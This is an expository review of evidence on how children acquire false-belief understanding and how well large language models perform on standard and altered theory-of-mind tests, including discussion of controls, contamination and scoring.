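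Correlations like these could arise because children who understand beliefs find it easier to learn words and sentences about them. Training studies can test which ability helps the other. In *The Influence of Language on Theory of Mind*, Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) randomly assigned sixty preschoolers who had failed tests of both false beliefs and complements to one of three groups. The groups were trained on false beliefs, complements, or relative clauses (the control). The children trained on complements also improved on theory-of-mind tests. Those trained on false beliefs improved on these tests without getting better at complements, so learning complements may help children develop theory of mind without being necessary for it.

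*The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), by Lohmann and Tomasello, tested the effects of grammar and other kinds of talk separately. Three-year-olds improved in false belief understanding after three sessions of either practice with complements or conversation about objects that look like one thing and are really another. The conversation included no words for mental states. Children who handled the same objects without accompanying talk didn't improve. This suggests that talk about different ways of seeing a thing can also help.

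These experiments show that language can improve children's performance, but they don't show that children normally learn about beliefs this way. Some researchers also used complements in the false-belief tests, so part of the improvement may have come from children understanding the questions better.

### Deaf children and the Nicaraguan signers

Deaf children provide evidence about the effects of learning language late. Those with deaf, signing parents learn a language from birth, but those with hearing parents often start later. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared the two groups in studies of 100 and 39 participants, using pictures of thoughts to keep the tests nearly free of language. Late signers did worse, even after allowing for grammar, spatial ability and impulse control. They may have done worse because they had missed years of conversation about what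 people think.

Hearing children with specific language impairment also have difficulty with theory of mind. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016) describes a meta-analysis of 17 studies and 745 children. On average, the children with language impairment scored 0.98 standard deviations below typically developing children of the same age, which is lower than about 84 percent of those children if scores are normally distributed. Children with language impairment may also have other difficulties, so the cause is harder to identify than in a training study.

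Deaf pupils at special schools in Nicaragua created a new sign language over several decades. The first generation had few signs for mental states, and later pupils made the language richer. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested eight signers from the first group and ten from the second, in 2001 and again in 2003. According to Scientific American, participants saw pictures of a boy leaving a room and another boy moving a toy from under the bed, then chose the picture that completed the story.

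The first group were adults by then, with far more social experience than any four-year-old, yet they used few signs for mental states and did not show that they understood false beliefs. Signers whose language developed between the two tests also improved at false belief. Change in both abilities within the same people is better evidence than a single comparison of groups, although the sample was small and the study did not control which signers learned more language.

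A nativist could say that the signers had an innate concept but couldn't use it in the test. The Transmitter points out that nobody had given them tests that measure where people look, so the results concern only explicit understanding. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) describes deaf adults who grew up with almost no conventional language and use gestures of their own. They succeeded at judging what others can see and at tests of representational change, which usually ask people to recall their own earlier mistake, but they showed limited understanding of others' false beliefs. Their successes make it less likely that testing itself caused their difficulty with false beliefs, but also suggest that a person can recognise her own past mistakes with very little language.

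Other findings complicate this account. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* reviews a study of deaf young adults in which neither skill at signing nor the age of learning to sign predicted scores on advanced tests of mental state reasoning. The result is hard to interpret because the study kept participants who had failed the control questions. In *Deafness, Thought-Bubbles and Theory of Mind Development*, Wellman and Peterson (2013) used drawings of thought bubbles to teach deaf children of hearing parents about beliefs. Of the 43 children in the study, those who had this training improved more than two control groups. A thought bubble marks its contents as somebody's thought, much as "Mary thought that" does, so a picture with the right convention may serve part of the function that de Villiers and de Villiers attribute to grammar.

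### Language against self-control

If children already have the concept of belief and only need to resist naming an object's real location, self-control should predict their scores on false-belief tests better than language does. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children and found a moderate link between false-belief understanding and executive function, a set of abilities that includes self-control. Language could also explain this link, because it helps with both.

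De Villiers and de Villiers tested both explanations with 258 children from subsidised preschools in Texas and Florida. The children's average age was 4.6 years at the start of the school year and 5.1 at the second testing. Each time, they answered 14 false-belief questions, some of which used thought-bubble pictures. In the self-control test, they had to obey a nice bird and ignore a naughty dragon. The language tests covered vocabulary, general grammar and complements.

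The researchers then predicted the children's end-of-year false-belief scores, adding one group of measures at a time. The table shows the additional share of variation in scores that each group of measures explained, first with language and self-control measured at the end of the year and then with both measured at the start.

| Added in turn | End-of-year measures | Start-of-year measures |
|---|---|---|
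| Age, gender and whether the child had a special curriculum | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| False-belief score at the start of the year | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Self-control | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Language | 12.7% | 7.1% |

The researchers entered self-control into the analysis before language, so it got credit for anything the two had in common, but it still added less than language did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used only the dragon game to measure self-control. Most children had full marks on that game by the end of the year, and a second test of self-control barely correlated with it.

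The evidence for complements is weaker than the evidence for language in general. Complements were the best language predictor when measured at the end of the year (standardised coefficient 0.31, against 0.20 for vocabulary), but vocabulary was better when both were measured at the start (0.26 against 0.14). In a fuller statistical model, early skill with complements had no direct effect on later false-belief scores and affected them only through later skill with complements. The strongest support for complements therefore comes from scores taken at the same time, which can't show which ability came first. A smaller study of 45 children by Boeg Thomsen and colleagues found influence in both directions.

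The human evidence supports a causal role for language in explicit false-belief understanding. It doesn't settle whether grammar, vocabulary or conversation matters most, or whether language creates the concept or makes an existing one usable.

### The argument from language models

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, used a language model to ask how much of this ability a learner could get from language alone. An argument against nativism based on such models might run as follows:

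1. Nobody builds a concept of belief, or a mechanism dedicated to beliefs, into a language model.
2. The model learns only from text.
3. After training, it represents what people believe.
4. So a general learner can acquire belief representation from text.
5. So children don't need an innate concept of belief.

The first step is fairly secure. Engineers build in a way for the model to relate each word to earlier ones, but the model uses it for every topic, and nativists about belief claim more than that people have powerful general machinery for learning.

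The second step needs care because the model that Trott and colleagues relied on was instruction-tuned. It answered 73 percent of items correctly, compared with 60 percent for the base model, so some of its success may have come from the extra training. This is no longer a serious obstacle, because a base model was among the best performers in the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues.

The third step is disputed. Trott and colleagues describe three attitudes to a model that passes the test. The first is that we should accept from a machine whatever evidence we accept from infants or apes. The second is that a machine without a body or a social life can't attribute beliefs, so its success shows that the test is faulty. The third, which they associate with Tomer Ullman, is that a test can be valid for people and invalid for models, because the two may reach their answers by different processes.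 This third attitude is reasonable, but it requires evidence about the processes. A nativist who credits infants with beliefs about beliefs because of where they look also needs a reason to reject similar behavioural evidence from a model.

If the third step is true, the fourth follows, with the qualification that people who already had the concept of belief wrote the text. They chose which thoughts to mention, used "thinks" differently from "knows", and made characters act on mistaken beliefs. A nativist can say that the concept was innate in the writers and that the model extracted it from their work. The model would then show that a *learner* can do without an innate concept, but not that a community could have developed the concept without one. Children also learn from speakers who have the concept, so this qualification does not weaken Heyes's account of how children learn it. But language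 models do not support her claim about how the concept first developed.

The fifth step depends on what the nativist is claiming. If the claim is that nobody could learn the concept of belief without already having it, one model that did so would refute it. If the claim is that human infants have the concept, as Baillargeon argues from experiments, a model has no bearing on it, because showing that a system can learn a concept doesn't show how children come to have it.

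The amount of text GPT-3 was trained on weakens the comparison further. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year and that GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion. By age four, when many children begin to pass false-belief tests, a child would have heard 12 to 44 million words, and GPT-3 received about 4,500 to 17,000 times as many. An ability that emerges only with that much text would not be evidence of what a four-year-old can learn.

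In the 2026 study, a model's size predicted its accuracy, and the amount of text it was trained on did not reliably improve the prediction. Every model was trained on vastly more text than a child hears, so the study can't show whether a large learner could manage with that little. Trott and colleagues recommend training models on realistic amounts. Even if such a model passed, children might reach the same answers in a different way. A model would match children more closely if it made their mistakes in the same order, such as answering "mouse" to the question about the slipper while handling sentences with "want" correctly.

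### What a model's failure would show

The reverse argument starts from the gap between models and people. Trott and colleagues found in both studies that the models' predictions didn't fully account for people's sensitivity to what a character knew. They infer that people use something else, which could be an innate capacity or experience beyond language. The gap alone doesn't show which it is, so a nativist needs other evidence that the capacity is innate.

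Children see Sally turn her back and hear the surprise in her voice. They make mistakes about where their own toys are, and other people correct them. A text-only model has none of these experiences, and the text it learns from leaves out much of what readers can picture for themselves. A model's failure might also come from its size, an unclear test item, or a gap in its knowledge about bags and boxes. The smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance on items that larger ones often got right, so an argument for nativism based on one model's failures may be undermined when a later model succeeds.

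Adults who grew up with little language had trouble understanding others' false beliefs, despite years of perception and social contact. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, conclude that watching people interact isn't enough without language. If a text-only model also has trouble with false beliefs, one explanation, an empiricist one, is that learners need both language and experience to connect it to.

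Researchers could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If adding video and interaction closed the gap, lack of experience would explain it. Researchers could also train two models on as much language as a child hears, identical except that one has a built-in structure for representing agents and their beliefs. If only that model succeeded, the result would support nativism much more strongly than any single failure does, though it wouldn't show that evolution gave children the same structure.

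### How the accounts change the standard of proof

Nativism doesn't imply that a language model can only imitate, because where a concept comes from and what it does are separate questions. Leslie could accept that a model had learned a structure with places for an agent, an attitude and a content. He would need to see that the model uses this structure for new agents and new contents, and doesn't treat "Sally thinks" as part of a familiar phrase. Baillargeon's emphasis on nonverbal evidence is harder to apply to a system that only produces words. The nearest equivalent is a story that never mentions beliefs and ends with an action.

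On Gopnik and Wellman's account, a theory should support explanations as well as predictions, so a model that predicts Sally will go to the basket should also be able to work out what she must have missed if she goes to the box and is surprised. For Perner, success with beliefs should come with an understanding of signs and maps that have become wrong. A model that handled only people's beliefs would have something narrower than the concept he describes.

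On Heyes's account, or that of de Villiers and de Villiers, people normally acquire explicit belief attribution by learning from belief talk, so it can't count against a model that it learned from sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred left". The test is whether the model can use what it learned when those sentences are absent. A model that only imitates belief talk may continue such sentences well but fail when a story describes only Fred hiding behind a curtain while Mary looks at an empty chair. A model that has learned what the sentences are for should predict that Mary will look for Fred elsewhere, while still recording that he is in the room.

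Researchers could also test these accounts with an experiment that would be unethical to perform on children. They could remove complements from a model's training text, or remove verbs such as "think" and "believe", and keep the stories about people's actions. If the model then handled false beliefs as well as before, it would have learned about beliefs from text without explicit belief talk. If it failed, but recovered after training on sentences with "said that", that would support the grammatical account of how a learner can come to represent beliefs.

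## Language models' scores on standard and altered tests

Language models first appeared to pass false-belief tests in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), by Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. Kosinski gave several models forty newly written stories like those psychologists use with children. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 percent of them, a January 2022 version solved 70 percent, and Davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90 percent. GPT-4, which Kosinski added soon afterwards, solved 95 percent. But the stories had no true-belief controls, so a model could have passed by always expecting the character to be wrong.

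Kosinski added controls in a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024. Twenty of its tasks use the unexpected-contents design and twenty the unexpected-transfer design. In one transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The task has three controls:

- John watches Mark move the cat.
- Mark phones John and tells him where the cat is now.
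- Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

The rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the wrong answer in the story with the phone call, and Fabricius's rule that someone who didn't see will be wrong fails when the cat is put back. Kosinski also swapped the basket and the box in all four stories, which makes eight stories per task. The model completes two sentences after each story, one about where the cat is and one about where John will look. It solves the task only if it gets all 16 completions right.

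The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks (90 percent of the contents tasks and 60 percent of the transfer tasks). Davinci-003's score dropped from 90 percent to 60 percent when Kosinski corrected flaws in the stories, and to 20 percent when he added the controls. Most of davinci-003's original score was therefore poor evidence of belief attribution, while GPT-4's held up much better.

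All-or-nothing scoring makes these percentages hard to compare with others. Suppose a model gets each completion right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. The share of tasks it solves is then:

$$p^{16}$$

A model that is right 98 percent of the time would solve about 72 percent of the tasks, and one that is right 90 percent of the time would solve about 19 percent. Real errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, but a model that scores 20 percent could still get most completions right.

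Kosinski compared GPT-4 to six-year-olds, using the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. That analysis counted children's correct answers to false-belief questions, whereas each of Kosinski's tasks required passing eight matched stories. The six-year-olds in Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's study did worse than chance on true-belief items, so they might have solved very few of Kosinski's tasks. The comparison roughly indicates the model's level on false-belief questions, but doesn't establish a developmental age.

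Kosinski also found that models' scores on the two kinds of task were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and suggested that a single ability might explain both. The correlation is weak evidence for an ability specific to belief, because newer and larger models are better at most things.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by Strachan and colleagues, reported a later, larger comparison of GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. The models took a set of theory-of-mind tests repeatedly. GPT-4 identified false beliefs at least as well as people did. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models got nearly everything right on the false-belief tests, so those tests couldn't have revealed much difference between them.

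### Ullman's alterations

Soon after Kosinski's first preprint, Ullman changed two of its stories so that the character should no longer have the false belief (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). He tested davinci-003, which had done best on the original stories before Kosinski added GPT-4.

In the first story, Sam reads the label on the bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam should believe it contained popcorn, the model still gave "chocolate" a 95 percent probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". But when the sentence was "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the model favoured "popcorn" by 58 percent to 36. Ullman had originally reported that it favoured "chocolate" here too, but traced that error to an accidental double space in the story.

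In another version the bag is opaque again, but Sam can't read. She can't learn anything from the label, so she has no reason to think the bag contains either chocolate or popcorn. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 98 percent. This is clearly an error, but the item is awkward to score because neither word is right.

Ullman then had a friend tell Sam that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. He also stated explicitly in the story that Sam believes her friend. The model still assigned "chocolate" a probability of 97 percent. This failure is harder to excuse than the one with the transparent bag, because the model didn't have to work out what Sam could see.

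The table gives the results for all eight alterations, four of the bag story and four of the cat story. The last two columns show the probability of the answer that is right in the original story. The second sentence is about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

| Alteration | What the character should think | "Believes" or "thinks" sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
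| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend tells Sam what is inside | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | In the new container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | On the box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | In the box | 97% | 94% |
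| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | 99% | 54% |

The last row is the best evidence that the model was following a familiar plot. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so the model didn't need to know anything about glass or labels to answer correctly. The phone call is less clear because Ullman left in a sentence saying that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which seems to conflict with Mark having told him.

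Kosinski replied that eight failures on variants of two tasks are anecdotes that don't show how often a model fails. Ullman had argued that averages are the wrong measure. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, a score of 99 percent doesn't show that it has learned to multiply. Ullman is right that such a failure reveals something about the machine's method, if a general method would have handled the case. But Kosinski's request for systematic evidence was also reasonable.

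### Systematic stress tests

Some of that evidence comes from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), which applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's original stories. The resulting set of 183 examples also includes the originals and some true-belief stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.

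On the transfer stories, GPT-4 got 97.5 percent of the original false-belief items right and 83.3 percent of those in which someone told the character about the move. It got 68.8 percent right when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them rather than in them. The older davinci-002 had scored 66.7 percent with transparent containers and 71.4 percent with the object on the container. Each figure is based on only a few stories, as there were 73 transfer examples in all.

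The decline doesn't necessarily mean that newer models had lost an ability. The right answer on all the altered tests is the object's real location, so a model that often ignores the character and names that location will do well. GPT-4 may have scored worse because it had learned more firmly that an absent character ends up mistaken. Shapira and colleagues suggest a further reason. People seldom write down the obvious, and stories in which someone believes the truth are dull, so models may have learned to expect a surprising ending.

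GPT-4 usually took account of what people had told the character about the move, so it wasn't simply naming the first location every time. But it usually failed to account for what the character could see on entering the room, which suggests it may have been missing a particular inference about sight.

Shapira and colleagues also used stories from ToMi, a computer-generated set that varies the standard plot by leaving out or repeating events. GPT-4 scored 87 percent on Kosinski's original stories but 52 percent on the ToMi stories, excluding questions about beliefs about beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts, and that a model that fails one theory-of-mind test doesn't have the ability in general. The second conclusion is too strong, because a model, like a child, can fail a test for reasons unrelated to belief.

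### A memorised plot or a missing inference

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated why models fail the transparent container test by adding one missing step at a time to the story. If stating a step corrects the answer, the model had probably failed to infer it. If the model keeps giving the familiar answer regardless of the added steps, a memorised plot is the better explanation.

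The study used 14 stories and sampled each model's answer 20 times per story. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
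| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Kosinski had suggested that davinci-003 might fail such items because it didn't understand transparency. For GPT-4 this can't be the main problem, because telling it that anyone could see inside made no difference. The statement that Anna recognised the contents helped most. The versions about visualising the contents and recognising the label also raised the score, so part of the improvement probably came from mentioning a mental state and from putting more text between the label and the answer. But neither version helped as much, even though the one about recognising the label has almost the same words as the most helpful one. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 percent even with the most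 helpful sentence, so it must have been missing something else.

These results count against the idea that GPT-4 was only matching a familiar plot, since the helpful sentence didn't make the story any more like the standard one. But they don't show that its ability to track belief was intact. Once the story says that Anna recognises what is inside, the model can give the right answer by connecting her to the real contents, which requires only the concept of knowledge. Chandra and colleagues' reduced programming language can also express that concept. As Pi and colleagues point out, inferring what someone knows from what she looks at is a crucial part of theory of mind.

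In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, including GPT-4o, which characters had perceived each event in a story or conversation. The models were right 78 percent of the time on ToMi stories and 93 percent on conversations that people joined and left. Even when the researchers gave them the correct list of who had perceived what, the models did worse on questions about characters' false beliefs than on questions about true ones. They had the information they needed but didn't reliably keep what was true in the story from affecting their answers about what a character believed. Three-year-olds' errors on false-belief questions are often explained the same way.

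Jung and colleagues improved the model's answers by having it list who perceived each event, then using a simple program to delete the events the character had missed. What remains is a true-belief story, so the model no longer has to separate the character's belief from reality because the program has already done it. A high score is therefore evidence about the model and the program together, not the model alone.

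People also make errors on altered items. According to Pi and colleagues, the human participants in Strachan and colleagues' study were relatively unsuccessful with the transparent container. One possible reason is that readers expect each detail to matter. If a story says that Anna reads a label, they may assume that the label affects what she thinks. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy explained children's failures on true-belief questions in a similar way. Shapira and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may also treat a misleading detail as relevant, because developers train them to be cooperative. A model's failure on an altered item is therefore hard to interpret without results from people who read the same words.

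### Contamination

A test is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the test or something close to it. This can easily happen once a test is published. Researchers put the stories in a paper or online repository, often with the right answers, and other people repeat them in textbooks, lectures and discussions. Developers then collect much of this text from the web for training. Shapira and colleagues add that a model may learn from related datasets and from its conversations with users.

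Altered tests can also end up in training data once they are public. Ullman declined to provide a program for generating more variations because a developer could train a model on its output, and the model could then pass without learning to reason about minds. He apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder by publishing his variations.

The models are unlikely to have seen Kosinski's exact stories in training. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training text dates from before September 2021. But a new story can still resemble an old one. Shapira and colleagues compare a story about a beer bottle labelled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The nouns differ, but the sentences have the same functions in the same order. Kosinski replies that a model can't reuse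 a remembered ending on his controls and reversed stories without adapting it, and that adapting it would take something like theory of mind. Training on similar stories is also part of his explanation, since he thinks the ability may develop from it.

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, varied how far their stories were from published ones. They used the original Sally–Anne story, a version with new names and objects, and a completely new scenario that kept only the kind of false belief. They did the same for a story about what one character thinks another believes. Averaged over the three versions, most of the 11 models did better than children of seven and eight on Sally's belief, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above the children on the harder story. Keller and Eisenmann report that even large models that passed the original harder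 story didn't always pass the rewritten ones. A drop of this kind is what we would expect if familiarity had helped, though a new scenario can also be more difficult for other reasons.

Researchers can check for contamination more directly if the developer publishes the training text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. They can search the text for the test's sentences and see whether a model does better on stories that appear there. This easily finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Researchers can't search the training text of closed models, which is why Shapira and colleagues call the claim that theory of mind emerged in the GPT models unfalsifiable. They are right about how any such ability arose, but new test items can still provide evidence about whether the models have it.

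### Scores of models from 2025

The results for Ullman's alterations come from models of 2022 and 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4-Fast. CogToM contains 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of test. The researchers asked each question five times, with its four options in different orders.

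The Llama-2 models from 2023 averaged between 45 and 55 percent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max exceeded 80 percent. On the kinds of test already included in earlier benchmarks, the 22 models' average accuracy per question was most often between 90 and 100 percent, so these questions no longer distinguish well between strong models. The models did about 15 percent worse on beliefs about beliefs than on simple false beliefs.

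The models did worst on questions about what another person perceives, with a median score of about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4's trouble with the transparent container also involved what a character can learn by looking. The two problems may be related, but some of CogToM's perception questions require the model to imagine a scene from another position, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to belief.

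CogToM's questions are mostly new, but the researchers wrote only examples of each kind of test and had GPT-5.1, one of the tested models, generate the rest. Trained graduate students then answered the questions independently, and the researchers revised or discarded any question where the students' answers differed from GPT-5.1's. This removes faulty questions, but it may also remove sound ones that GPT-5.1 gets wrong, so GPT-5.1's score could be too high. Qwen3-Max's similar score is less open to this objection.

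The models also had to answer immediately with a single letter. Reasoning models normally write out intermediate steps first, which gives them more opportunity to work out what a character knows. They might supply the step that Pi and colleagues had to add for GPT-4. Asking older models for steps had mixed effects. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4's score on ToMi from 70 to 73 percent but lowered its score on a broader set of social questions from 79 to 72 percent. CogToM's scores don't measure how much written reasoning helps newer models, and they don't cover any model released in 2026.

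### Matching people's answers or their computation

Researchers could disagree about what a model is doing even if it got a perfect score. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about these results largely because they haven't made clear whether they expect a model to behave as people do or to use the same computation that produces people's behaviour. Hu and colleagues add that many tests also measure things other than theory of mind, which makes both successes and failures harder to interpret.

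A test of whether a model behaves like people should compare its answers with the ones people give, including their mistakes, as Strachan and colleagues do. A model that always says "popcorn" for the transparent bag is correct, but it doesn't match people if they often say "chocolate". For the same reason, a score above the human average isn't necessarily a sign of a more humanlike theory of mind.

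A correct answer is only indirect evidence about a model's computation, because many procedures can produce it. Kosinski's controls rule out several simple procedures at once. A procedure that tracked Sam's belief should have handled at least some of Ullman's alterations, such as the trusted friend. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend also testing for other explanations, such as learned associations. Animal researchers have built their case this way, by combining many experiments that each exclude a different alternative.

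A model could also represent beliefs without computing them as people do. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both get 55,593 for 213 × 261, and the calculator is multiplying even though it works in binary. Likewise, a model might keep a separate record of what Sam believes and use it to predict her actions, but build that record in a way no human brain does. It would fail a strict test of humanlike computation but still represent her beliefs. So an error that people never make, such as GPT-3.5's response to a double space, shows that the model differs from us, but further tests are needed to tell whether it differs in how it represents belief or in how it processes the story's text.

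## Tests that separate belief from belief words

The word "thinks" can push a language model towards answering with an object's old location, whatever the character saw. A model could therefore pass any false-belief test that uses the verb without working out what anyone believes. To detect this, researchers have to vary the verb and what the character saw independently.

### The twelve stories and their sixteen versions

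The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote for their 2023 study separate belief from belief words. In one of the 12 stories, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean either leaves before the move or watches it and then leaves. He later comes back for the book, and the passage ends with either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The order in which the passage mentions the two places also varies. Each of these variations stops a different simple rule from working, such as always naming the place mentioned last.

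| What varies | A rule that scores only 50 percent as a result |
|---|---|
| Whether Sean sees the move | Always name the box, or always name the basket |
| Which place the passage mentions first | Name the place that comes first |
| Which place the passage mentions last | Name the place that comes last |
| Whether the last sentence has "thinks" | Name the box after "thinks" and the basket otherwise |

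Sean leaves the room in every version, so a model can't rely on the familiar plot where anyone who leaves ends up mistaken. Models may still follow simple rules to some extent. GPT-3, for example, favoured the box more when the passage mentioned it first, but this preference helped on as many passages as it hurt.

A model could still score very well by detecting a word such as "watches", or by following the rule that people go where they last saw an object. A high score therefore shows at most that a model responds to what the character saw.

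The human scores also need care because they depend on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online. Each read one passage, completed its last sentence from memory on a new page, and then answered two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either question wrong and 30 others. Of the remaining 613, 82.7 percent completed the sentence correctly. Among everyone who named one of the two places, including those who got a question wrong, the figure was 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5 percent.

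Trott and colleagues prefer the higher figure, 82.7 percent, because three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that those people hadn't read the story properly. That is reasonable, but the figure then covers only readers who remembered both places. The researchers didn't apply the same filter to GPT-3, although it answered both check questions correctly on only 86 percent of the passages.

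When Trott and colleagues let GPT-3 produce any word, it was still right 73.4 percent of the time, so comparing only two words hadn't inflated its score much.

### Results from 41 open-weight models

In the 2026 study, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character had seen, after Trott and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. All 14 correctly gave the second location a higher probability when the character had watched the move. Average accuracy across all models was only 56.4 percent. The best models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B (13 billion parameters), reached about 74.5 percent, the same as GPT-3 in the earlier study.

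Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But size, the amount of training text and instruction tuning together accounted for less than half of the variation in accuracy between models, and OLMo 2 13B did better than models more than twice its size. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models through an online service, most of them with 70 billion parameters or more. The answers of all seven depended on what the character had seen, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4 percent, and none beat OLMo 2 13B.

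The prompt format made little difference. Asking the 21 instruction-tuned models a question, instead of having them complete a sentence, raised their average accuracy from 59.4 to 62 percent, but the best models didn't improve.

### What the models' probabilities leave unexplained

People did better than every model, but the gap in accuracy doesn't show whether the models' word probabilities miss something that affects people's answers. To test this, Trott and colleagues predicted each person's answer with a regression of this form:

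$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 L + b_2 K + b_3 C + b_4 F + b_5 R$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the person names the start location, and $L$ is a language model's log-odds for the same passage. $K$ indicates whether the character missed the move, $C$ indicates whether the last sentence has "thinks", and $F$ and $R$ indicate the order in which the passage mentions the places. The baseline $a$ can differ between stories.

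If $L$ already reflected everything about the character's knowledge that affects human readers, $b_2$ would be zero, and removing $K$ from the equation would make the predictions no worse. Trott and colleagues fitted the equation with and without $K$ and compared the results. If $K$ added nothing, the usual statistic for this comparison would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. It was at least 123.6 for each of the 41 models and at least 117.6 for each of the seven larger ones.

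None of these models' probabilities account for the whole effect on people of what a character saw, but another learner might still be able to get the whole effect from text. If ice-cream sales depended only on temperature and we had a faulty thermometer, knowing the month would still improve our predictions. Likewise, a weak model's log-odds may be a poor measure of what the statistics of language contain, and a better model's log-odds might leave less for $K$ to explain.

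The models in the main sample had up to about 32 billion parameters, and those in the additional sample had up to 72 billion. Neither sample included the strongest closed models. The equation also assumes that people's answers change linearly with the model's log-odds. If the true relation is curved, $K$ may partly reflect that curvature.

In a separate comparison that didn't involve $K$, the log-odds of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 13B explained 26 percent of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage, more than any other model's. Larger models generally explained more.

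### A high score that comes from the verb

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used the same passages to test 17 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They searched the published training data of the OLMo models for the passages and didn't find them. The data included pages that linked to the researchers' online archive, but the saved copies didn't contain the stories.

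Across the models, the word "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had seen it. One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the paper's table and statistical analysis both show this pattern. The table below compares three OLMo 2 models, at the end of their main training on text, with two simple rules. Each of the four passage types has 48 items.

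| Responder | Missed the move, "thinks" | Missed the move, action | Saw the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, action | All 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first location | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| First location after "thinks", second otherwise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.2% | 4.2% | 68.8% | 100% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 93.8% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 89.6% | 64% |
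| OLMo 2 32B | 97.9% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 75.0% | 73% |

OLMo 2 13B scored 93.8 percent on false-belief passages with "thinks", but testing it only on those passages would have been misleading, because always naming the first location scores 100 percent on them. On the true-belief passages, the model was right only 18.8 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 50. Its 64 percent over all the passages isn't directly comparable to the 74.5 percent that Trott and colleagues report, since they tested the model after further training.

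The scores also show how much the model responds to what the character saw. The relevant quantity is how much more often it names the first location when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. This equals the two accuracies added together, minus one:

$$\text{shift} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{missed}} + \text{accuracy}_{\text{saw}} - 1$$

When the passage uses "thinks", OLMo 2 13B names the first location on 45 of 48 passages if the character missed the move and on 39 of 48 if the character saw it, a shift of about 13 percentage points. When the passage uses an action instead, the shift is about 44 points. Either simple rule would produce a shift of zero, so the model isn't just following one of them. People's accuracy of 82.7 percent corresponds to an average shift of about 65 points.

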